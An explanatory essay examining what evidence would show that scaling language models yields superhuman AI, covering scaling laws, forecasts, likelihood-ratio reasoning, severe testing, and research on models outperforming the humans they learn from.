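# What would count as evidence that scaling language models leads to superhuman AI

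## The claim, and how evidence can bear on it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power ("compute"). Some forecasters expect that continuing to scale models this way will produce AI that exceeds humans in all areas. Others, including researchers who helped invent the underlying methods, expect this approach to fall short.

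*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that people in the same organisations, with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Missing information therefore does not explain the split. People disagree partly because "scaling leads to superhuman AI" can mean several things, and an observation that supports one of them may have no bearing on another.

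### How developers build a language model

The core of a language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes a very large collection of mostly human-written text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network's error is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gave one tenth. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any style but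 has not yet been trained to follow instructions or solve problems for a reward.

The model gets that practice through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward. At first the reward mostly reflected human preferences between answers. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, the reward increasingly comes from software that marks attempts at tasks with clear right answers, such as programming tasks and mathematical proofs. The article credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but adds that most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining.

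After training, the parameters stay fixed, but developers can still get better answers by using more compute on each one. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning first, or produce many candidate answers for a search procedure to choose from. It may also use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reports that over the past year the training stages after pretraining have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute use.

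Scaling means increasing parameters, data and compute together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that when the three grow in the correct ratios, prediction improves smoothly, following a power law. In a power law, each doubling of an input cuts the error by about the same fraction, so each further improvement of the same size requires a larger increase in the inputs. A scaling law is a formula of this kind fitted to past training runs.

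The increases in scale have been large. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplying these factors gives about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

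### What exactly the forecast claims

The narrow claim is that scaling up pretraining on human text is enough by itself to produce superhuman general intelligence. The broad claim is that pretraining is enough when it is followed by reinforcement learning, search and tool use, and all of these are scaled up. The distinction matters because critics often argue against the narrow claim, while the systems that impress people also use these other methods.

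Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his argument on 30 November 2026 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and nearly all the public text on the internet amounts to 20 to 30 trillion. At three bytes per token, that is roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

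The arithmetic is correct, but it compares bytes, and equal numbers of bytes need not teach the same amount. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while a textbook condenses centuries of people's observations into a megabyte. Even a perfect version of the argument would count only against the narrow claim, because a model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the failure is doing more than imitating text.

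"Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a given task. A system can be superhuman at one task and useless at everything else, like DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system can also be superhuman at many tasks but have large gaps between them. Genewein and colleagues think current models already exceed humans in many respects but are not yet general enough. Superhuman general intelligence means being better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

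Published forecasts often concern other levels of capability. RAND sets a lower bar with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which it defines as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The DeepMind study sets a higher bar with "superintelligence", which must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Evidence that AGI is near is not automatically evidence that superintelligence is.

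### The forecast as a chain

The forecast is easier to test once its steps stand apart. To get from today's models to superhuman general intelligence by scaling, all of the following would have to hold:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers add parameters, data and compute.
2. Lower loss brings higher scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare models.
3. Higher scores reflect real ability, as opposed to familiarity with the test.
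4. Ability goes on rising past the level of the best humans.
5. It does so across nearly all cognitive tasks, including those that no software can mark.
6. Money, chips, electricity and data keep growing for long enough.

A chain of this length can be doubtful even when each step is likely. If, for illustration, each step has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has a 53% chance. To be 80% confident in the conclusion, a forecaster would need about 96% confidence in every step.

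Under the broad claim, though, later steps do not strictly depend on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning can raise ability on a task even if the loss on human text has stopped falling, so a failure at the first step would refute the narrow claim but only weaken the broad one. The last step may be the most likely to fail. Genewein and colleagues suggest that whether anyone can sustain scaling through many more orders of magnitude may be a more central question than whether scaling would suffice. RAND cites an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032, and leaves open whether machine-generated data can fully replace it.

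### Who believes what

RAND cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of those who think scaling will lead to superhuman AI. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. RAND puts Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (April 2025), in the same camp. This camp also expects algorithms to improve, but considers those improvements minor compared with the effect of more compute.

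There are at least three opposing expectations. One is that progress will stop near human level. The most familiar argument for this is that a model trained to imitate people can at best equal them, which needs a separate discussion. Another argument is diminishing returns. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) converts a scaling law for loss into a curve of scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and compares language models to a dog that is gifted at catching frisbees but will never learn general relativity. The choice of test weakens the argument, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the curve must therefore flatten even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

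Genewein and colleagues think AI progress is unlikely to stop near human level, at least for groups of AI systems. Digital systems can run faster and make exact copies of themselves, and the researchers find it hard to deny that millions of fast human-level copies would amount to superintelligence. So even if single models plateau, a large organisation of them might not be limited to the same level.

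A second expectation is that models become superhuman only where a machine can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which proof checkers and software tests can easily supply, but nobody has a comparable way to check a diplomatic strategy or a judgement of character. LeCun draws nearly the same boundary. 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated. But he gives a different reason. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he holds that language models do well at code and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, and that most information in the real world is far harder to predict. The two explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that are easy to check but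 physically messy, such as assembling furniture with a robot arm.

The third expectation is that superhuman AI requires a new method, and its holders disagree about which:

- LeCun's company AMI Labs is building "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions.
- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, dated the "age of scaling" to 2020–2025 and said that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".
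- David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that aims to reach superintelligence through trial and error, without imitating human data at all.
- Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, compares a language model to a net that always has some holes however densely one weaves it, and wants to join it to a system that manipulates explicit concepts.

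Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, holds a view between those of the camps. In an interview that Transformer quotes, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

It is unclear what counts as a "new method". Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is insufficient even for human-level AGI, but they describe the missing pieces, such as learning continuously after release and handling unlimited context, as "evolutions" of that approach and not a change of paradigm. If developers add continuous learning to a language model and the result surpasses people at nearly everything, those who thought scaling was enough and those who thought a new method was needed could both say they were right. To be testable, a forecast has to name in advance the additions that would count against it.

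The well-known sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in April 2025 that AI will change the economy slowly. RAND classes this as a view about how fast society adopts a technology. Someone could hold it and still expect superhuman systems soon, so it is outside this dispute.

### What RAND thinks would settle it

According to RAND's April 2026 review, whether scaling is enough to reach AGI is arguably the central disagreement in forecasting it. The review splits this into two questions: whether scaling laws will continue to deliver gains at the largest scales, and whether those gains will amount to general intelligence. Language models drafted most of the review under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised the text.

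According to RAND, those who answer yes to both point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that no known principle implies a point at which they should fail. They also take the wide range of tasks large models can do as a sign that the models are learning something general. Those who answer no think that current systems lack basic capacities such as causal reasoning, or that fluent language can exist without understanding. A stronger sceptical view is that current systems may also be unable to invent the methods that would replace them, so people would have to make the breakthrough.

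RAND finds the evidence mixed. Scaling laws have been remarkably consistent, and large models perform competently across coding, mathematics and medicine. But RAND also cites failures on problems that differ in kind from the training data, and unreliable reasoning over several steps. The study it cites for those failures dates from 2024, so it tested models much less capable than those now being debated.

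RAND looks to training runs costing $10 billion or more to resolve the matter. Both camps expect further benchmark gains at that scale, so better loss and benchmark scores alone would not decide between them. RAND therefore asks whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems, to tasks that need causal inference, and to long tasks with many steps. The case for scaling becomes much stronger if they do, and the case for a new method becomes much stronger if performance on these tasks stays brittle despite the extra compute. RAND concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a test that reliably separates real generalisation from skilful interpolation between known examples. Even a pass would not show that scaling leads to superhuman AI, because RAND is asking about human-level AGI. It also could not vindicate the narrow claim, because a $10 billion run today would include a great deal of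 reinforcement learning.

### Measuring how much an observation should count

RAND sets benchmark gains aside for a reason that applies to every kind of evidence in this debate. An observation favours a claim only so far as it was more probable under that claim than under a rival. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. To update a belief, one turns it into odds and multiplies:

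odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The reader then learns that a new model has beaten the old record on a familiar exam, which had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so the odds rise to 0.48 and the reader's belief rises to about 33%. Now suppose the reader had instead learned of something with a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio would be 10, so the odds would rise to 4.3 and the reader's belief would rise to about 81%.

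| Illustrative observation | Probability under the claim | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by both sides | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 33% | 18% |
| Surprising to the rival | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 81% | 18% |

A more impressive-sounding event isn't necessarily more informative. The second observation had only about an even chance of occurring if the claim were true, but it raises the claim's probability far more than the first because it was very unlikely under the rival hypothesis. When everyone expects scores to rise, a rise increases the claim's probability by three percentage points, while the absence of a rise would reduce it by twelve, as the last column shows.

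Observations with small likelihood ratios can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.125, would raise the reader's belief from 30% to 58%. If ten benchmark scores all rise because developers trained on similar problems, they count as closer to one observation, and belief should rise only to about 33%.

Leaving out a rival hypothesis is a worse error. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo gives an example in *Severe Testing* (Mayo 2025). One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis is infinite. Yet seeing one white swan is almost no evidence for 90% in particular, since we could also have seen one if 30% or 60% of swans were white.

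The same mistake is easy to make in the scaling debate. Suppose an AI system outperforms the best mathematicians, and that this had a probability of 0.9 if the broad claim is right and 0.05 if progress stops near human level. The ratio is 18, so if these are the only two possibilities, a 30% belief in the broad claim rises to 89%. Now add a third view, that models become superhuman only where answers can be checked, and suppose the event has a probability of 0.85 under this view. If the broad claim starts at 30% and its two rivals at 35% each, the broad claim rises to only 46%, the view that superhuman ability stays within checkable fields rises to 51%, and the view that progress stops near human level falls to 3%. These figures are invented too, but with any similar numbers, success in mathematics mostly rules out a halt near human level and barely changes the relative odds of the other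 two views.

### Severe tests

Mayo's second objection to relying on likelihood ratios alone is that they depend only on the observed data, not on how someone selected those data. Her remedy is the severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and it would probably have failed had it been false. If the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test" (*Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, 2018).

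Her example comes from medicine. Between 2007 and 2010, over 100 patients signed up for Duke University trials of a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit each of them. Its developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept those that the model fitted best, so the fit would have looked excellent even if the model were worthless. When two outside researchers kept the data for building the model strictly separate from the data for testing it, its predictions were no better than chance.

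A company that tries its new model on twenty benchmarks and publishes the six most flattering results would similarly have had something to publish in any case. Defenders of likelihood ratios can account for this by asking how probable it was under each view that the company would choose to publish a score of 90%, rather than that the model would score 90%. This correctly moves the ratio closer to 1.

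RAND's proposed test could be severe if its organisers wrote the unfamiliar problems after the model's training had ended, set the pass mark before the test, and published the result whatever it was. They would also have to include tasks that software can't mark, because without them the broad claim would probably pass even if superhuman ability never spread beyond problems that software can mark.

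## Does training on human text set a human ceiling?

People who expect AI to stop improving near human level usually point to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. On this view, a perfect learner would write as people do, mistakes included, so more data and compute would bring a model closer to human level but never past it.

The loss formula supports the first half of this argument. Suppose 70% of the people who write about some question give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one. A model gets the lowest average loss, 0.61, by assigning the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. If it gave the right answer a probability of 90%, its loss would be 1.64, so training would push it back towards the common mistake.

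*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner cannot beat the best expert it learns from, in a setting where a random expert answers each question and the learner fits the answers with unlimited data. The best fit is the average of the experts' answer distributions, so the learner's score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the learner scores 60%.

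The theorem is correct, so any reply has to show that real language models violate one of its assumptions. It assumes that the learner gives answers in exactly the proportions it learned, that every expert is equally likely to write about every topic, and that the test questions are of a kind the experts answered. It also compares the learner with people who had all their information when they wrote, which a model predicting their text often lacks.

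### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, makes this last point with prime numbers in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). The internet probably contains a list, he writes, whose lines each give the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" could start from 89 and 97 and multiply. A model predicting the line gets 8,633 first and has to factor it, which is much harder and soon becomes impractical as the primes grow.

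Scientific papers have a similar structure. The methods section describes what the researchers did, and the results section reports numbers that they often could not have predicted. News reports likewise describe events that nobody foresaw. The theorem still holds for such text, but the "best expert" is now someone who already knows the outcome. A model that came close to matching that expert after reading only the methods section would be better at forecasting experiments than any scientist.

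Yudkowsky adds that predicting a person's mistakes differs from being prone to them. An actress who knows someone well enough to guess their errors can play those errors on stage without being prone to them herself. The model also has to predict each word with a fixed amount of computation, even though the writer may have spent an hour on a few lines of verse.

Readers who reviewed the post objected that the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of the score a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky concedes that language models obviously won't learn to factor large numbers. One defender restated the post's claim more modestly, saying that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That version is right, and it shows that the objective itself sets no human ceiling, but it doesn't show that the gains past human level are large. If only a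 small share of text rewards superhuman prediction, most of what a model learns will still concern ordinary sentences.

A model that can predict something better than people can may not show that ability when asked a question. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should give the same wrong answer as an astronomer of the time. But if given the opening of a log entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the true position. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

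### Averaging away individual errors

The theorem also doesn't apply if the learner doesn't answer in the proportions it learned. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right about 75% of the time.

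Majority voting improves accuracy only if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time but they all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 60% of the time, however many vote. Voting lowers accuracy if the judges err independently but each is right only 40% of the time. A majority of three is then right 35.2% of the time.

Lowering a language model's sampling temperature can act like a majority vote among the sources it learned from. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer with its learned probability. A lower temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model has learned to give the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, it picks the right answer 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Close to zero, it always picks the answer that most of its sources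 favoured.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting a learner can beat its best expert only if its temperature is lowered. Lowering it works whenever the most popular answer is better, on average, than the best expert's answers. This can happen even with a single expert. If someone knows the right answer but makes occasional random mistakes, a model that learns from this person and always gives its most probable answer will avoid those mistakes.

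### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. The games came from about a billion that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. The researchers didn't give the models the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

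At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Neither model beat the players it learned from without a low temperature, as the theorem predicts. In rating systems of this kind, a 450-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93%, so the first model would have beaten nearly all the players in its training data.

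Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sound move is still the most common choice.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in those games. In common positions, moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000, less in those of players up to 1300, and least in those of players up to 1500. Random errors may explain the gap between a 1000 player and a 1500 player, but the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player comes from a difference in understanding, which a vote among players who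 all lack that understanding can't make up.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another. All three models ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a model with 50 million parameters can play from a written record. Either way, the models played at the level of ordinary amateurs, far below the best humans. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

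### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes three ways a model can outperform the people it learned from. In "skill denoising", the model averages out their errors. In "skill selection", it answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In "skill generalisation", it combines knowledge from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

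The researchers tested these ideas with a network of facts about invented people and places. They simulated experts who each held a partly false version of the network, and trained the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs these experts wrote about it. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model got over 80% right at low temperature. The correct answer could be the most common one without a majority because the experts' wrong answers were scattered. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

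Real people often have the same misconceptions, which limits denoising. Selection can still work, because people tend to write about what they know. Imagine a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of biology questions correctly, and a biologist with the reverse scores. On a test with equal numbers of both, each gets 60%. If both write equally often about each subject, a model that copies them faithfully also gets 60%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the biologist writes 90% of the biology text, the model gets 84%, even without lowering the temperature. If those proportions are reversed, it gets 36%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts, the model can beat both only if, on the whole, whoever writes more about a question also answers it better.

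Cunningham makes the same point, noting that a language model will answer questions about insects like an entomologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. The people who talk most about conspiracy theories may be the least accurate, so imitating them could make a model less accurate than the average person on that subject.

His mathematical model also shows how combining knowledge can produce an answer that nobody had. Suppose a field yields 5 tonnes of grain on average. Irrigation adds 2 tonnes and its absence subtracts 2, while fertiliser adds 1 and its absence subtracts 1. One farmer has seen a field with both (8 tonnes) and a field with fertiliser alone (4). Another has seen a field with both (8) and a field with irrigation alone (6). Neither farmer can work out the yield of a field without irrigation or fertiliser, but someone who has read both farmers' notes can calculate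 it as 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 tonnes.

The inference works only because the effects of fertiliser and water add up. If fertiliser did nothing without water, the answer would be wrong. Combining knowledge therefore requires a correct assumption about how the pieces fit together, and a learner's design and training determine which assumptions it makes. Abreu and colleagues built a verbal version of the test, in which one expert knows the first link of a two-step fact and another knows the second. A model can answer the two-step question if it learns the links as reusable parts, which happens if learning them that way is simpler than memorising every combination.

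Cunningham mentions two further ways a model could surpass the people whose text it was trained on. First, it could be better at finding patterns. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that simple statistical formulas beat experts at some clinical judgements. Second, it could draw on tacit knowledge, which is what people can recognise but not explain or produce on demand. A model that has learned which texts people find persuasive could search for a more persuasive text than any person would write. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings, whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

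Which of these routes matters depends on how one defines "better than humans". Cunningham distinguishes four grades:

1. The model makes smaller errors than people do on average.
2. It makes smaller errors than the average of everyone's answers.
3. It makes smaller errors overall than the best single person.
4. On each question, it makes a smaller error than whoever is best at that question.

Denoising and selection can easily reach the first three grades. A chatbot that is competent at law, cryptography and Russian literature already knows more subjects than any one person. But superhuman general intelligence requires something close to the fourth grade, since it means beating the best chess player at chess and the best lawyer at law. Selection can at most equal the best person in each field. To go further, a model has to combine knowledge, find better patterns or draw on tacit knowledge.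 In 2023 Cunningham could not think of a clear-cut question that a language model had answered correctly but no human could.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues' study for Google DeepMind describes a possible limit it calls the "abstraction barrier". According to this hypothesis, AI systems that learn mainly from human writing can recombine concepts people have already formed but cannot form new basic ones. Such a system might be superhuman only in speed and memory.

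Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as today, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models have such concepts only because people worked them out from observations over centuries and wrote them down. If this barrier is real, models are improving rapidly on benchmarks because they are mastering what humans already know how to define and check, and progress may slow once they have mastered it.

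Other work supports parts of this view. According to *Language and Thought* (2025), language models get abstractions "premade" from their training text, while people learn many of them, such as objects and causes, without language. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) draws on the philosopher Immanuel Kant for the idea that a new basic concept makes new patterns thinkable. It also cites an argument that language models struggle to make leaps like the one from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

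The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind study. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that nothing in a computer's physics makes a given voltage a "1" or a word. Someone has to assign that meaning, which requires concepts, and they form concepts by picking out what their experiences have in common. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes a being with experiences and cannot create one, just as a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar.

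Lerchner's argument is about consciousness and puts no clear limit on performance. By his account, voltages alone determine what a computer does, and the meaning of its symbols has no effect. If so, a lack of experience cannot stop the computer from printing the equations of a new physical theory. Simulated sugar can't feed anyone, but a correct equation is equally useful whatever produced it. Lerchner accepts that a clustering program can find regularities in data, and denies only that these are genuine concepts. That distinction doesn't matter to a forecast of AI capabilities if the regularities improve predictions. He also expects highly capable general AI, which he thinks will be a tool without feelings.

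The thought experiment has a different weakness, the lack of a human comparison. No scholar in 1600 could have reasoned from books to general relativity either. People reached it through three centuries of new instruments, measurements and mathematics, none of which the model gets. A fairer test would ask for one step at a time, such as deriving Newton's law of gravitation from tables of planetary positions. The experiment as described is also impossible to run, because people had not written trillions of words before Newton. Researchers can only approximate it with models trained on text from before some cutoff date.

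A model's failure to make the full leap to relativity would hardly count against the forecast, because failure is likely whether or not the barrier exists. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier. The thought experiment gives no evidence either way, because we can only guess its outcome.

It is also unclear where recombination ends and a new concept begins. Mathematicians usually define a new object in terms of old ones, and Newton's "force" ties together mass and acceleration. If many new concepts are combinations of old ones, a system that is very good at combining concepts could form them. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, but a new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new concept.

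The barrier counts mainly against the narrow claim, as does LeCun's comparison of text with vision. Genewein and colleagues think that overcoming the barrier may take systems that learn from experiments, which the broad claim allows for. They also think such a system would have to wait for chemical reactions and living organisms, as human scientists do, so its progress in chemistry and biology would depend on the speed of experiments as well as on compute.

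### Two claims that it is impossible

A more sweeping objection is that learning from human data cannot produce even human-level AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical proof of this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program of limited length that does at least somewhat better than chance at producing behaviour a human might show.

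Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is NP-hard. Every known method that solves all cases of an NP-hard problem needs explosively more computing time as the problem gets larger. The researchers regard this result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data and fewer methods than Dr Ingenia. They conclude that systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" of human thought.

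Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The informal argument is about data on human behaviour, but the formal proof covers data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic code. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn the patterns in every such source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour may be far easier to learn because it has a lot of structure, such as the rules that chess moves must follow.

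Guerzhoy points out that if the proof were sound, replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs and their labels" would prove that computers cannot learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Computers have done this since 2012. One could even prove that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions don't justify the lower bound, because the proof makes her task easier in some ways and possibly much harder in another.

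To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn with the particular methods engineers use, though those methods may suit it well. Guerzhoy does not claim that this is impossible, or that he has proved human-level AI is possible. The success of language models fits his position better, because they already predict human text far better than chance. The theorem is supposed to rule out that kind of success, although it only concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

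Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose past averages don't reliably predict their future, so no model we can build will capture their behaviour. This argument would be strong if AI needed an exact model of the world, but people run companies and raise children without one. To be superhuman, a system only has to handle the same unpredictability better than people do.

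### How far above human level?

Showing that a model can exceed the people it learned from is much easier than showing how far it can go. Averaging can't correct errors that most people share. If most people hold the same misconception on 30% of questions, a model that gives the majority answer can't score above 70%, however many votes it counts. Selection can at best match the best available person in each field. Combination has no such obvious limit. In mathematics, every theorem follows from axioms that are already in print, so the limit depends on how long a chain of correct steps a system can find, and the theory of imitation does not predict how long that is.

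The chess experiment therefore counts heavily against a strict ceiling, where models never beat their sources, but barely helps decide between the other two views. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the strict ceiling, 50% to progress stopping somewhat above human level, and 30% to the broad claim. The chess result is impossible under the strict ceiling and about equally likely under the other two views. The broad claim therefore rises to about 37.5% and the view that progress stops somewhat above human level to about 62.5%, which leaves the odds between them at about 3 to 5. Changing those odds would require evidence on whether the gap between a model and its sources grows with scale, which this experiment can't provide because Zhang and colleagues trained chess models of only one size.

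## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

Scaling laws are the main evidence on how language models change as they grow, and people often cite them as a reason to expect superhuman AI. The formulas fit past training runs well, but the best-established ones describe how well a model predicts text, not what it can do.

### How researchers fitted the laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data or compute, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as data and compute were plentiful. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times more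 compute cut the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. For a fixed number of parameters, the number of layers and the width of the network made little difference.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of these lines, but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that flattening into their formula. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this curve to the final losses:

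loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

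Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares it with Gopher, an older and larger model trained with about as much compute, and with a hypothetical model that has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
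|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the last model needs 100 times more compute than Chinchilla. Its loss is 0.12 lower, which means the typical probability it gives the correct token (the geometric mean) is 16% rather than 14%. An ideal predictor would reach 18%.

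Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, which supported the law. The same work overturned some advice drawn from the first laws. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They also found that the line relating compute to the lowest achievable loss curves slightly, so fits to very small models give different predictions from fits to larger ones.

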